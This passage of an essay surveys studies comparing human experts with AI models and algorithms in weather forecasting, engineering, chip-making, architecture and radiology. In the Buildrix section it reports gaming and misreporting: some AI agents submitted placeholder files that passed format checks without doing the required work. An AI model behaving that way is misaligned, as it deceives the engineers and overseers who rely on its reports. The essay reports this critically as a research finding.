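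A forecast can be more accurate on average and still be harder to use. Suppose one source's predictions of a hurricane's point of closest approach are off by 10, 70, 10 and 60 miles in four successive updates, and another's are off by 60, 50, 40 and 30. The first source has the smaller average error, at 37.5 miles against 45. But an official who relied on it and ordered an evacuation after one update would have reason to call it off after the next.

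Forecasters therefore hold back when a model shifts suddenly, to see whether the change lasts. Lowry writes that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy by doing this. Some of the gap between the official track and DeepMind's comes from a choice about what makes a forecast useful. The scores can't show how much of the gap comes from this choice and how much from automation neglect.

Lowell is also a single storm. Cangialosi and colleagues found that between 2023 and 2025, official Atlantic forecasts for four and five days ahead were steadier than those from HCCA and the main physics-based models, but their comparison did not include DeepMind's model. A computer could also produce steadier forecasts, for example by averaging the model's last three, and a fair test would compare the forecasters with a smoothed version like this.

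### When one forecast stands apart

Forecasters often face a model whose forecast differs from most of the others. Counting the models on each side is a poor way to choose between them, because physics-based models solve similar equations from similar observations, so five with matching forecasts may all share the same error. For example, the older models as a group were wrong about Isaias.

The models' past errors give a better guide. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the average three-day track error was 102.7 nautical miles for the European physics-based model and 66.5 for DeepMind's. If their errors were independent and neither leaned to one side, the best average of the two would weight each by one over its squared error:

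weight on DeepMind = (1/66.5²) / (1/66.5² + 1/102.7²) = 0.70.

A forecaster with only these two models should then draw the track 70% of the way from the European prediction to DeepMind's. But the models' errors are probably correlated, since both start from much the same estimate of the atmosphere's current state, and that raises the weight on the better model. Once the correlation reaches about 0.65, the best average gives the European model no weight. A blend can therefore be less accurate than the best model in it, even if blending seems more cautious.

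When one model disagrees with the rest, however, somebody should check how often it was right in past disagreements, as with Meehl's clinicians. That record is a better guide than overall accuracy, because a model that is less accurate than its rivals overall can still be worth considering when it disagrees with them. In the February 2026 blizzard in New York, a traditional model that forecasters distrusted turned out to be right, but one success doesn't show that they should have believed it.

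A model's prediction may justify action even if the model is usually wrong when it disagrees with the others. Suppose a model predicts a blizzard that no other model shows, and such lone predictions have come true three times in ten. A blizzard is still less likely than not. But if failing to prepare for one does five times as much harm as preparing for nothing, a city should get its snowploughs ready whenever the chance of a blizzard is above one in six. The hurricane watches for Isaias followed similar logic. Forecasters must draw a track as a single line, so they have to choose one possible landfall or a point between them, but a watch can cover several.

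### Not knowing why

Forecasters are used to asking why a model predicts what it does, and with a physics-based model they can look for the cause in the weather it simulates. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that depending on an AI model "makes us a little uncomfortable", because meteorologists like to know the reason for a right answer. Lowry said they also don't know why such a model gets a forecast wrong.

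This discomfort didn't stop the Center from using DeepMind's model for Isaias, because the model's record was enough. But a good record on track doesn't justify trusting a model on strength. In 2025 the European centre's AI model predicted tracks about as well as DeepMind's, yet its wind forecasts were worse than those of a simple formula based on past storms. A forecaster who relied on them would have badly underestimated hurricanes' strength. In August 2026 the European model's developers introduced a correction that cut the wind error to a third in tests on 2025 storms, though so far only for the version that produces a single forecast.

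By the time forecasters have a full season of scores for one version of an AI model, they may also be using a newer one. Lowry told Meszaros that developers can update AI models within months or even weeks, while physics-based models change at most once a year. For Isaias, at least, all the current versions of DeepMind's model did about equally well.

An explanation of the model's forecast would help most when a storm is unlike those the model learned from, because it has no track record with such storms. National Weather Service staff hope current research will show forecasters why a model produced its forecast, but Hogsett expected a fuller explanation to take a few years.

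### What the forecasters add

Hogsett also said that the official forecast was more skilful than any individual model. That is true for the older models. In the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, the official track forecast had about 5% more skill than the best of them. But the Center's own scores show that the official forecast was not more skilful than DeepMind's model in 2025.

The forecasters do better against the aids they used to depend on. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the official track forecast beat the simple consensus at every range and HCCA at every range except five days. Part of that success may have come from DeepMind's model, whose predictions the forecasters could see.

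Forecasters do best on wind speed, particularly over the next 12 hours, where they beat DeepMind's model in both oceans. Fresh observations may explain this. While Isaias was strengthening, aircraft were measuring its winds and checking whether its eyewall had formed, and forecasters used these reports to decide how strong it would get. The reports were contextual information to the extent that the model hadn't yet received them. Forecasters also had smaller errors than the other models when Atlantic storms strengthened rapidly between 2023 and 2025, but DeepMind's model didn't exist for most of that period.

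Brennan emphasises a different contribution, turning a forecast into information about surge, wind and flooding that people can act on. Track and wind errors don't measure this. To test it, researchers would have to compare the Center's warnings with warnings drawn automatically from a model, and count the people each set would have left unwarned or evacuated unnecessarily.

Combining DeepMind's track forecasts with HCCA's wind speed forecasts, which a computer could do automatically, sets a higher standard for forecasters than DeepMind's model alone. On Franklin's preliminary figures to early September 2026, the combination would have had smaller errors than the official forecast in both track and wind speed, which the Center scores.

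## Comparisons in architecture and engineering

Direct comparisons between experts and models are rarer in architecture and engineering than in medicine or weather forecasting, because a structural engineer may never find out whether a rejected design would have been better. A hurricane forecaster, by contrast, learns within days how good a forecast was.

Naser (2025), in *The Engineer's Dilemma*, a review of how the law might treat machine learning in construction, notes that structures vary in materials, complexity and local constraints. A model's good record on past buildings is therefore weaker evidence about the next building than a good record on past mammograms is about the next mammogram.

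Failures are also rare. Suppose one engineer's buildings each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing, and another's each have a 1 in 100,000 chance. If they design 200 buildings each, both will very probably retire without a collapse, and no one will be able to tell from their records which was the safer designer.

Engineers also get feedback slowly. Prevatt (2026), in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, argues that they develop judgement by seeing how structures age and fail over many years. The profession may still not act on what it learns. After a tornado hit Lubbock, Texas, in 1970, researchers worked out practical ways to make houses withstand extreme winds, but according to Prevatt, builders in tornado-prone areas still put up houses with much the same weaknesses.

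Researchers mostly avoid these problems by simulating designs, or by studying products they can test quickly, such as computer chips. A simulation can compare two designs for the same site, but only on the qualities its makers chose to include.

### Predicting what people will like

Researchers can measure how well architects predict other people's taste, though not whether their own taste is good. Brown and Gifford (2001), in *Architects predict lay evaluations of large contemporary buildings*, asked practising architects to predict how the public would rate such buildings. The predictions correlated poorly with the public's actual ratings. The architects seem to have been unable to set aside their own criteria and use the public's instead.

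A model could do better than this, but models can misjudge taste too. When researchers had a machine-learning model and a group of people judge the same architectural objects, the model's aesthetic judgements were far from the people's. If the aim is to predict what people like, that gap is the model's error, because people's own ratings are the standard. But the architects and the model judged different things, so these results don't show which predicts taste better.

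An architect who wants to know what the public will think can show the drawings to a few hundred people. The architect may still go ahead with an unpopular design, since pleasing the public is only one possible aim.

### Engineers and AI agents on the same building projects

A building's performance is easier to score. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Buildrix*, compared engineers with AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task on their own, on eight tasks. The tasks came from projects that engineers had already completed, and included predicting how many people would be in a building the next day. The agents ran on six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

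The agents scored 78 out of 100 on average, and the engineers scored 84. An agent took nine minutes and cost $0.58 per attempt, while the engineers reported spending 8 to 160 hours on each task.

The six-point gap is hard to interpret because the engineers helped set the test. Each engineer worked with an AI reviewer to define the scoring for a task, and the researchers accepted the task only if the engineer's own result met every pass mark. This guaranteed the engineers a 100% success rate, compared with 79% for the agents. On two tasks the engineers scored only 27 and 56, and the agents matched or beat them. The published average implies a mean of about 98 for the engineers on the other six tasks, where the agents must have trailed by about eight points or more.

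Some of the agents' failures had little to do with engineering ability. For example, the GPT agents had no internet access on a task that required downloading weather data. But several agents responded to missing tools by filling the required files with placeholder values. These files passed the format checks even though the agents had not collected the data or run the simulation, so an engineer who checked only that everything was there would have accepted them.

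The agents' scores also depended on how clearly the engineers described the work. The average score on seven of the tasks was 27 with the engineers' original requests and 75 after the engineers answered the AI reviewer's questions about what they wanted, which took a median of 65 minutes. In most failures with the original requests, the agent did reasonable work but delivered it in a form the researchers couldn't check, such as one combined file instead of seven daily ones.

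Jiang and colleagues also gave the agents the engineers' advice on how to do each task, which lowered the average score from 77 to 74 and the success rate from 79% to 68%. One task was to model a heat pump, and the engineer's own method had scored 94.4. Fifteen of the 18 agents that received this method followed it step by step and got the same score. In eleven attempts, agents instead examined the model's errors at each outdoor temperature, found a cold-weather operating mode that the engineer had missed, and scored at least 99.5.

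### What architects say about trusting AI

Pouliou, Palamas and Horvath (2024), in *Decisions We Should Put in the Algorithm*, interviewed eight architects aged 27 to 37 from six European countries in late 2023. All eight said they did not trust AI tools. Most said they couldn't see how to base a design decision on a result if they couldn't find out why the tool gave it. One, who developed software at a large practice, said architects could not "go to the client with a number and not explain this number".

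The same architect was willing to base decisions on an algorithm if its scientific method was known. This condition is weaker than requiring a reason for each result. An architect could meet it by explaining to a client how a program estimates heating costs in general, even if nobody could trace a particular estimate.

Architects are using AI despite their distrust of it. The Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA, 2025) reports that the share of practices using it rose from 41% in 2024 to nearly 60% a year later. But architects can use AI without relying on its judgement. Those whom Pouliou and colleagues interviewed had tried it for jobs such as generating images and thinking of a company name, where a bad result does little harm. RIBA's report also includes a warning from May Winfield, a lawyer at the engineering firm Buro Happold, about asking a chatbot whether a design is safe to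 build, when a false yes could be catastrophic.

What people tell an interviewer may also differ from what they do at work. *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025) describes people designing gear trains with a model that suggested each next part. One designer was experienced enough to disagree with the model, but he chose its top suggestion. When the model rated all the options equally, he became frustrated and indecisive instead of using his own intuition. This evidence comes from only one person.

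### Engineers against algorithms in chip-making

The most detailed comparison of engineers and algorithms concerns plasma etching, in which chip-makers use an electrically charged gas to cut tiny features into a silicon wafer. An engineer has to find a "recipe", a combination of settings such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. Each real test costs more than $1,000, so engineers typically try only about a hundred of the possibly trillions of recipes.

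Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) turned this search into a game in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*. The researchers worked for Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and built a simulator of a process that etches a deep, narrow hole. Players chose 11 settings for each recipe, and the simulator returned six measurements, such as the hole's depth and its width at the top. A recipe succeeded if all six met their targets. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of recipes submitted cost another $1,000. A randomly chosen recipe had a 0.003% chance of success.

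Six engineers with doctorates played. The three senior ones, who had more than seven years of experience, needed about half as much money as the three juniors to make the same progress. The best of them reached the target for $105,000.

The researchers then tested three algorithms that use Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far, then chooses the next recipe by weighing those that look promising against those it has little information about. The algorithms began with 32 random recipes and no knowledge of plasma physics. Each made 100 attempts, and only 13 of the 300 beat the best engineer. The researchers let one attempt run past the $105,000 limit, and it reached the target for $739,000.

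The result changed when the engineer went first. The researchers gave the algorithms the best engineer's early results and a narrower range for each setting, then let them finish the job from one of five handover points. At the earliest point, the algorithms spent less than the engineer had alone in only 20% to 43% of attempts. At the third, the best algorithm finished for a median total of $52,000, about half the engineer's cost. Later handovers cost more because the engineer's extra recipes added expense without helping the algorithm much.

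### Why "human first, computer last" won

The engineers made fast progress at the start because they knew roughly what each setting does. The narrower range alone raised the chance that a random recipe would work 90-fold, from 0.003% to 0.27%. But the researchers estimated that random guessing within that range would have beaten the engineer only 13% of the time, so the algorithm's choices mattered as well.

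The engineers slowed down near the target because they had to satisfy all six requirements at once, and a change that corrects the width of a hole can spoil its depth. In 95% of their recipes, they changed only one or two settings at a time, while the algorithms changed many together. Changing one or two settings makes results easier to interpret, but it is a slow way to adjust settings that affect one another.

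The rules made the contest harder for the algorithms in some ways. The algorithms tested one recipe at a time, for $2,000 each, while an engineer who tested four at once paid $1,250 for each. The algorithms also ignored the pictures of the hole that the engineers could see. But the researchers identified the best handover point only after trying all five, and a company with a new process would have to guess it. The game also covered just one process, which was simulated. *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, a talk about the study, describes the simulator as "not precisely predictive".

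The engineer gave up control at the handover, so nobody could override the algorithm. The experiment therefore can't show whether engineers at work would leave it alone, which Kanarik and colleagues expect to be difficult. The recipes came without explanations, and some that were chosen to gain information looked like a step backwards. An engineer who stepped in whenever a recipe looked that way could lose the savings.

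### The opposite order on a real machine

In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) tested a similar algorithm on real equipment. Laser dicing cuts a finished wafer into separate chips, and as in the etching game, there were 11 settings to choose. A process engineer refined the standard settings, which were fast but chipped the wafer badly. The algorithm searched for about three weeks, testing its choices on wafers. An engineer then refined the algorithm's settings for one round.

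| Who chose the settings | Wafers per hour | Cutting lines with chipping | Strength of chips, front / back (megapascals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 3.01 | 1% | 443 / 419 |
| Algorithm | 3.25 | 10% | 475 / 424 |
| Algorithm, then engineer | 4.03 | 5% | 444 / 388 |

All three results met the product requirements, and the differences in strength were within the normal variation between chips. The combination was 34% faster than the engineer alone. It also caused somewhat more chipping, so some of the extra speed may have come from accepting more damage within the allowed limit.

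The algorithm's own lead is less secure. The researchers tested four versions of its settings, and two were slower than the engineer's. A third, which gave priority to speed, reached 3.34 wafers per hour but cracked the corners of 16% of the chips, which made it unacceptable. The algorithm also saved no time or material. Three weeks is about what an engineer would need, and the search used four wafers where an engineer would typically use two or three. What it saved was expertise, because a technician could run it. (Four of the researchers worked for the company that makes the machine.)

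Some of the algorithm's settings for the final laser pass, which repairs the cut edge, contradicted engineers' usual rules of thumb. An engineer who saw only the settings might well have rejected them. The researchers could test the settings by cutting a wafer, looking for cracks and bending the chips until they broke, so they didn't have to decide beforehand whether the rules of thumb were right.

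Neither experiment compared the two orders, so they don't necessarily disagree about whether the engineer or the algorithm should go first. Kanarik and colleagues never let an engineer refine an algorithm's recipe, and Leeftink and colleagues never gave the algorithm an engineer's finished settings to improve. The goals also differed, because the etching game ended as soon as a recipe met fixed targets, while in laser dicing there was always a faster process to look for. Engineers also shaped the laser search before it began by deciding how much weight the algorithm should give to speed, strength and neatness. The study doesn't report what the first engineer would have achieved with another round of refinement, so it is unclear how much of the jump to 4.03 came from the algorithm's starting point.

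In a third study, *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) report that a new method found an etching recipe in five attempts, compared with at least 20 for the engineer–algorithm team and 84 for a senior engineer. The comparison is less informative than it appears, because they took the last two figures from Kanarik and colleagues but tested their own method in a simulation based on artificially generated data. The five attempts also exclude the method's earlier practice on a model of the machine.

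### Designing a device from a specification

Choosing settings for a known process is a narrower job than designing something new. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 26 design tasks, mostly for chips that guide and filter light. One task was to separate four colours of light into four channels without using too much power or letting heat from one channel disturb the next. The agents could test their designs in simulation, and a separate program then rebuilt and scored the final version.

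The best agents met the performance targets on five of the 26 tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score, produced a valid design for each of the 16 open-ended tasks, one that obeyed the manufacturing rules and physical limits. But only two of these designs performed as required. A reviewer who checked only whether the designs were valid would have approved the other 14 as well.

The other ten tasks allow a rough comparison with human engineers, because the agents had to reproduce devices that researchers had already published. A score of 0.5 meant matching the published device. The agents' averages ranged from 0.23 to 0.42, and they rarely matched the original. But they had only about two hours per task, a limit the original designers didn't face. No engineers attempted the tasks under the same conditions, so the results don't show how an engineer would have done in two hours.

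### Designs that nobody can explain at first

An engineer designing part of a radio chip traditionally picks a known shape, such as a spiral, and adjusts its dimensions in simulation until it works. *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization* (2026) contrasts this with inverse design, in which a computer works out the shape from the behaviour the engineer wants. One way is to divide the area into a grid and have a computer select which squares to fill with metal, which may produce a shape unlike any in a textbook.

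Engineers can check an AI-designed part by measuring it, so they don't need to understand it before using it. *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements* (2026) describes a filter that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. Researchers trained a model on random grid patterns and their simulated behaviour, then used it to guide the search for a good pattern. Afterwards they mapped the electric field across the filter. The signal followed paths like those in an ordinary transmission line at the frequencies the filter lets through, while the energy stayed near the input at the frequencies it blocks. The researchers concluded that this "somewhat" resembles how conventional filters behave, so examining the finished design gave them a partial explanation of how it works.

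Engineers may sometimes be able to control how conventional an AI-generated design is. *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) cites work by Sengupta and colleagues on AI-designed amplifiers for very high radio frequencies, including a 2026 conference paper on controlling a design's style from "classical" to "non-intuitive". If a classical version performs as well as a non-intuitive one, an engineer has good reason to prefer it because it is easier to examine and repair.

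Unfamiliar shapes aren't always better. In *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures*, searching over local adjustments to a structure's geometry worked better than searching over individual squares. Changing squares freely can also break electrical connections or produce a pattern that a factory can't make.

Gravitational-wave detectors use lasers to measure tiny distortions of space caused by events such as the merger of two black holes. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) reports more than 50 AI-generated designs that outperform the plans for the next generation of detectors under realistic constraints. The researchers say they worked out the ideas behind designs that had at first seemed unorthodox.

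The evidence for these designs comes from simulation. A chip designer can make the chip and measure it, but nobody will build 50 giant detectors to see which works best. Understanding why a design should work therefore matters more here than it does for the filter, because it helps a physicist look for something the simulation left out, such as a source of noise.

The researchers published their interpretations of both the filter and the detectors together with the designs. They were specialists who set out to understand their designs, but a company that only needs a working part might never try.

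### What the professional bodies ask for

Building codes mostly assume that engineers use established formulas and well-tested materials. Naser found in early 2025 that the codes gave no explicit guidance on machine learning. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) and the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) had considered data-driven methods but had no explicit provisions for machine learning. But some codes allow any method that an engineer can show is at least as safe as the standard one. Under these codes, an engineer could use a model's design if simulations or physical tests supported it, without having to explain how the model produced it.

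The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* gives firms more practical advice. A senior engineer should review designs that AI produces, and firms should tell clients what they use AI for. Firms should not give the most junior engineers access to AI tools that do graduates' traditional work until those engineers have shown that they understand the process themselves. Staff need a way to report safety concerns, anonymously if necessary, and the firm should be able to shut down an unsafe tool and trace the projects it may have affected.

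The guidance also notes that the law in many places requires "competent persons" to carry out design. It raises the question of whether an engineer who uses AI meets that requirement, but leaves the firm to answer it.

Review by a senior engineer is sensible, but experienced reviewers can still miss mistakes, as the mammogram experiment with planted errors showed. The review is a much stronger safeguard if the engineer redoes the calculation independently than if they read the design and look for something odd.

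### Whether site experience catches what calculations miss

Rustell (2026), the founder of an engineering software company, makes the case for human judgement in *What's the role of engineering judgement in the age of AI?*, published by the Institution of Civil Engineers. The article describes an engineer reviewing an AI-generated design for a retaining wall. The calculations are correct and the design meets the code, but she looks at photographs of the site and says, "I don't like this ground". She remembers a similar site where an unrecorded trench had changed the drainage. She orders more boreholes, and they reveal trapped groundwater that the first survey had missed.

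The article is Rustell's opinion, not an ICE rule, and the story is an illustration with no named site or date. The story is a believable broken-leg case because the engineer knows something the model was not given. Testing the claim would also require counting the times an engineer disliked the ground and the boreholes found no problem.

The engineer doesn't have to be right very often to justify extra drilling. Suppose extra boreholes cost £20,000, and finding hidden water before construction saves £1 million. Drilling is worthwhile whenever the chance of hidden water is above 2%. If 0.5% of sites have it, the engineer's unease justifies drilling only if she feels it at least four times as often at sites with hidden water as at sites without it. If 3% of sites have it, the firm should drill even when she has no opinion, and her experience is useful only if her lack of concern brings the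 estimated chance below 2%.

A calculation can catch a problem that people on site miss. In 1981 a five-storey apartment building in Cocoa Beach, Florida, collapsed while workers were pouring concrete for the roof, killing 11 of them. The floor slabs were 8 inches thick, but the American concrete code required at least 11 inches unless the designers calculated how far the slabs would bend. A routine check against the code would have flagged the slabs before anyone poured them.

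Neither story shows how often experience reveals errors in calculations, or the reverse. Boreholes could provide better evidence, because they reveal ground conditions long before a building has had time to fail. A firm could ask its engineers to record their concerns about each site before drilling, then drill at the sites that raised concerns and at some that raised none. If it drilled only where engineers had concerns, it would learn how often they raise false alarms but not how often they miss a problem.

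## What researchers see when they watch professionals at work

Records of overrides rarely include the reasons for them. A hospital's computer may record that a radiologist rejected a blood clot software had flagged, but not whether the radiologist recognised a flaw in the image, knew something about the patient or was in a hurry. To find out, researchers have to watch people work or ask them.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists, from before and after an American hospital system introduced software that flags clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged in its first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have slipped into automation bias, and the records fit both explanations.

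The records also included how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the software's alerts. Radiologists who did this for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the flagged clots, while those who did it rarely and those who did it often both agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first of these two 81% groups was bypassing the software and the second was checking it carefully. An observer in the room could see whether a radiologist was bypassing the software or checking it.

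### Three departments in one hospital

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports ten months of observation at a large American teaching hospital, starting in January 2019. The researchers spent more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists, watched them make over 1,000 diagnoses, and held 33 interviews. The radiologists were also teaching students and junior doctors, so they often explained their reasoning aloud as they worked.

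Three departments each used a different AI tool. In published tests, all three had performed about as well as radiologists. None of the tools gave reasons for its answers, and the departments' radiologists formed their own opinions before looking at the output.

| | Chest | Breast | Children's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's task | Find lung nodules and judge whether they might be cancer | Find abnormal areas on a mammogram and judge whether they might be cancer | Estimate how mature a child's bones are |
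| What the tool showed | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes marking suspected cancers | A bone age in years and months, rated normal or abnormal |
| Conflict with the radiologist's first opinion | In most cases | In a large majority of cases | In about two-thirds of cases |
| Usual response | Investigated, and regularly changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the mark and dismissed it | Looked at the same X-ray again and rarely changed the estimate |

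Conflicts were this common partly because even small differences counted as conflicts. In the children's department, the tool might give an age of 6 years 4 months, while radiologists chose the closest match from a textbook with one picture for each year. In published tests, the tool and radiologists agreed in over 95% of cases on whether a child's bone age was normal. If they agreed as often at this hospital, most of the conflicts over exact bone age did not affect whether it was judged normal.

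### Questioning the tool's answer and one's own

When the chest tool circled an area that a radiologist had not reported, the radiologist zoomed in, adjusted the contrast and compared the scan with earlier ones. The radiologist also scrolled through the neighbouring slices, because a blood vessel continues from slice to slice while a nodule ends abruptly. Lebovitz and colleagues call this checking "AI interrogation practices". The radiologists couldn't question the software, so they examined the marked area and reconsidered their decision not to report it.

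One radiologist, Dr T, was puzzled when the tool drew three circles in places where he had reported nothing. He examined all three, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another, Dr F, dismissed two circles because he recognised pieces of bone that can look like nodules. Radiologists felt surer of their final diagnosis after these checks, even when they overrode the tool.

The checking took extra time when these radiologists were already under pressure to work quickly. They thought it was worthwhile because they knew they could easily miss a nodule, such as one hidden behind a rib. When the software failed one day, Dr V put the scan aside, messaged and then phoned a technician, and started another case while she waited. She finished the report without the tool, but reluctantly.

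Clinicians may also check a tool that shows its reasoning. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians tried a system that displayed the basis for its predictions. The experts challenged its logic, while junior clinicians used it to organise their own analysis. At the hospital with the three departments, senior and junior radiologists used the tools in much the same way, perhaps because the tools showed no reasoning for the experts to challenge.

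### Why two departments mostly ignored their tools

The breast and children's radiologists were as positive about AI in general as the chest radiologists. But each breast radiologist assessed more than 100 patients a day, at under three minutes each. One extra minute per patient would have added over an hour and a half to the day. The tool also gave them little help with their hardest task, deciding whether an abnormal area was cancer. Many of its marks were on scars or calcium deposits that they had already judged harmless, sometimes because earlier mammograms showed the same thing.

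The children's radiologists had little to examine besides the X-ray and a textbook. Dr D estimated one boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, then saw that the tool put it close to 10. She checked both again, found nothing new, and kept her estimate.

Lebovitz and colleagues therefore suggest that professionals are more likely to investigate a conflict if the tool reduces their uncertainty, they have time, and they have other evidence to check its answer against. A comparison of three departments can't show which condition matters most. The consequences of accepting the tool's answer may also have mattered. A chest radiologist who accepted the tool's circle had another nodule to measure and assess, and most people have harmless nodules. In breast imaging, accepting a mark could mean calling a healthy woman back for more tests.

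The researchers regard the chest department as the one where AI added to the radiologists' expertise. But they had no long-term results for the patients, so they could not tell whether the chest radiologists became more accurate or only more confident. Nor could they tell whether the breast radiologists were wrong to dismiss so many marks. If five in 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the tool marks an area that the radiologist considered normal in 500 of those 1,000, then at most 1% of the 500 have cancer. A quick look at such a mark may be enough, although a radiologist who gets used to dismissing marks may also dismiss the rare correct one.

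*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey about software that detects bleeding in the brain. Of 65 respondents, 22 said the time they spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits. Lebovitz and colleagues saw tools from 2019, and radiologists might look longer at the marks of a newer tool that raises fewer false alarms.

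### Designers who have to beat a score

In some workplaces, professionals aren't free to override the model. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025) studies a Japanese company whose designers make online advertisements. Since 2020, the company has used a model that predicts how well an advertisement will perform. Designers upload their drafts and get a score with no explanation. They must generally keep revising until their design scores higher than the project's most successful current advertisement.

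The company's records would therefore show designers deferring to the model almost every time, but in interviews the 12 designers expressed much less trust in it. One recalled that a picture of the Earth exploding had scored highly in a campaign aimed at women. Another had noticed that some designs with winning scores did no better in use than the advertisement they were supposed to beat. A third had at first tried to get the highest score possible, but came to doubt that high scores meant much and now stopped as soon as a design passed. Ten of the 12 complained about spending time on small changes to raise a score when they had only about 50 minutes for each design.

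Some disappointing results are to be expected, because a designer who tries many versions and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to pick versions the model has overrated. The selective labels problem also arises here, because designers see only some of the model's mistakes. They learn when a high-scoring design performs badly, but a design that scores too low doesn't run, so nobody finds out whether it would have done well.

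The designers did find the score useful for ending indecision and for answering sales staff who asked why they had chosen an image. One thought the model could judge what would appeal to men in their sixties better than a woman in her twenties could. That is plausible, given how poorly the architects in Brown and Gifford's study predicted the public's taste. Several designers coped by leaving effectiveness to the model and taking responsibility for how the design looked. One of the most experienced designers thought effectiveness and appearance were inseparable, and still distrusted the model.

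The interviews may understate the designers' dissatisfaction. A manager selected the designers, and the interviewers worked for the parent company, which had built the model. Ogawa and colleagues also acknowledge that the designers who disliked the model most may have left.

### Planners who decide how certain a forecast looks

Professionals who pass on a model's prediction also influence how much weight others give it. *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous* (Leonardi and Leavell, 2026) compared two urban planning organisations in the western United States that used UrbanSim, software that simulates how a policy might change a region over 20 years. The study drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026).

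Planners at one organisation, which the researchers call Ocean, emphasised how detailed and sophisticated the model was. They showed people three-dimensional scenes and talked about what "will happen". At the other, called Mountain, planners used ordinary charts, left out much of the detail and kept discussions of what residents wanted separate from the modelling.

People who viewed Ocean's scenes began to treat them as the real future and saw little need for planners to interpret them. Leonardi and Leavell call this illusion "artificial certainty". People at Mountain continued to treat the model's output as something to discuss, and the planners kept their influence.

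The study gives reason to be careful about how organisations present forecasts, but it doesn't show that Mountain made better plans. Nobody can check a 20-year forecast until 20 years have passed, and two organisations may differ in many ways besides how they present a model. Planners also have an interest in keeping their own work necessary. Leaving out detail can prevent false precision, but it can also make a forecast's mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Showing several forecasts based on different assumptions would show the uncertainty and keep the detail.

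### When professionals say they rely on their own expertise

Yu, Chen and colleagues interviewed 16 people from medicine, law, journalism, and public health and welfare, some of them researchers who had worked closely with practitioners (*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, 2025). Interviewees often mentioned knowledge of the person or case. One doctor said an option that seemed objectively best could be worse for a particular patient. A legal expert said a lawyer who had read every document in a case would sometimes notice one that an algorithm had wrongly treated as irrelevant.

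In *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, radiologists said the software could not compare a mammogram with earlier ones, and that it flagged the after-effects of surgery and radiotherapy as possible cancer. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, clinicians who treat people with several long-term illnesses doubted that a tool could account for everything that matters, including a patient's social and cultural circumstances. Of the 20 clinicians, 16 wanted an experienced clinician and an informed patient to oversee any decision. Eleven would be comfortable trusting advice that matched usual practice, but others were wary, especially of unfamiliar suggestions.

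These reasons aren't equally good. A patient who would rather have a shorter life with less pain can reasonably refuse the treatment that a model recommends for survival, even if its prediction is perfect. An earlier mammogram that the software didn't have adds relevant context. Unfamiliarity is a good reason to check advice but a weaker reason to reject it, because a tool is most useful when it suggests something correct that the professional would not have thought of.

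Some people avoid a tool because they can't question it. Yu, Chen and colleagues quote a legal expert who pointed out that a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert witness but not a risk score. By contrast, a public-health worker was happy to get spreadsheet formulas from AI, because a wrong formula doesn't work.

Other reasons are more mundane. In *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, users of a fracture-detection tool explained why they sometimes didn't use it. The most common reason, given by 21 people, was that the result came too late. Fourteen cited a lack of trust, and five said they were already confident in their diagnosis. A researcher who later compares diagnoses with predictions could easily mistake a decision made before the result arrived for an override.

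### What they say and what they do

Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described a careful routine. They read the chest X-ray, form a diagnosis, consult the AI and then return to the image wherever the AI disagrees with them. The breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues watched did roughly the same but often only glanced at the image the second time, a difference that might not come out in an interview even if everyone answered truthfully.

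Professionals also say they want explanations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of acute-care clinicians said that understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust. But in experiments, explanations have improved people's decisions only slightly on average.

Knowledge of the patient can't explain every override. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors on cases of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The doctors disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of the cases displayed. When they changed their minds, 9% of the changes were from a right answer to a wrong one, even though the AI was correct. Experienced doctors were more likely to make such changes. The doctors were judging displayed cases, so they probably knew little about the patients that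 could justify an override.

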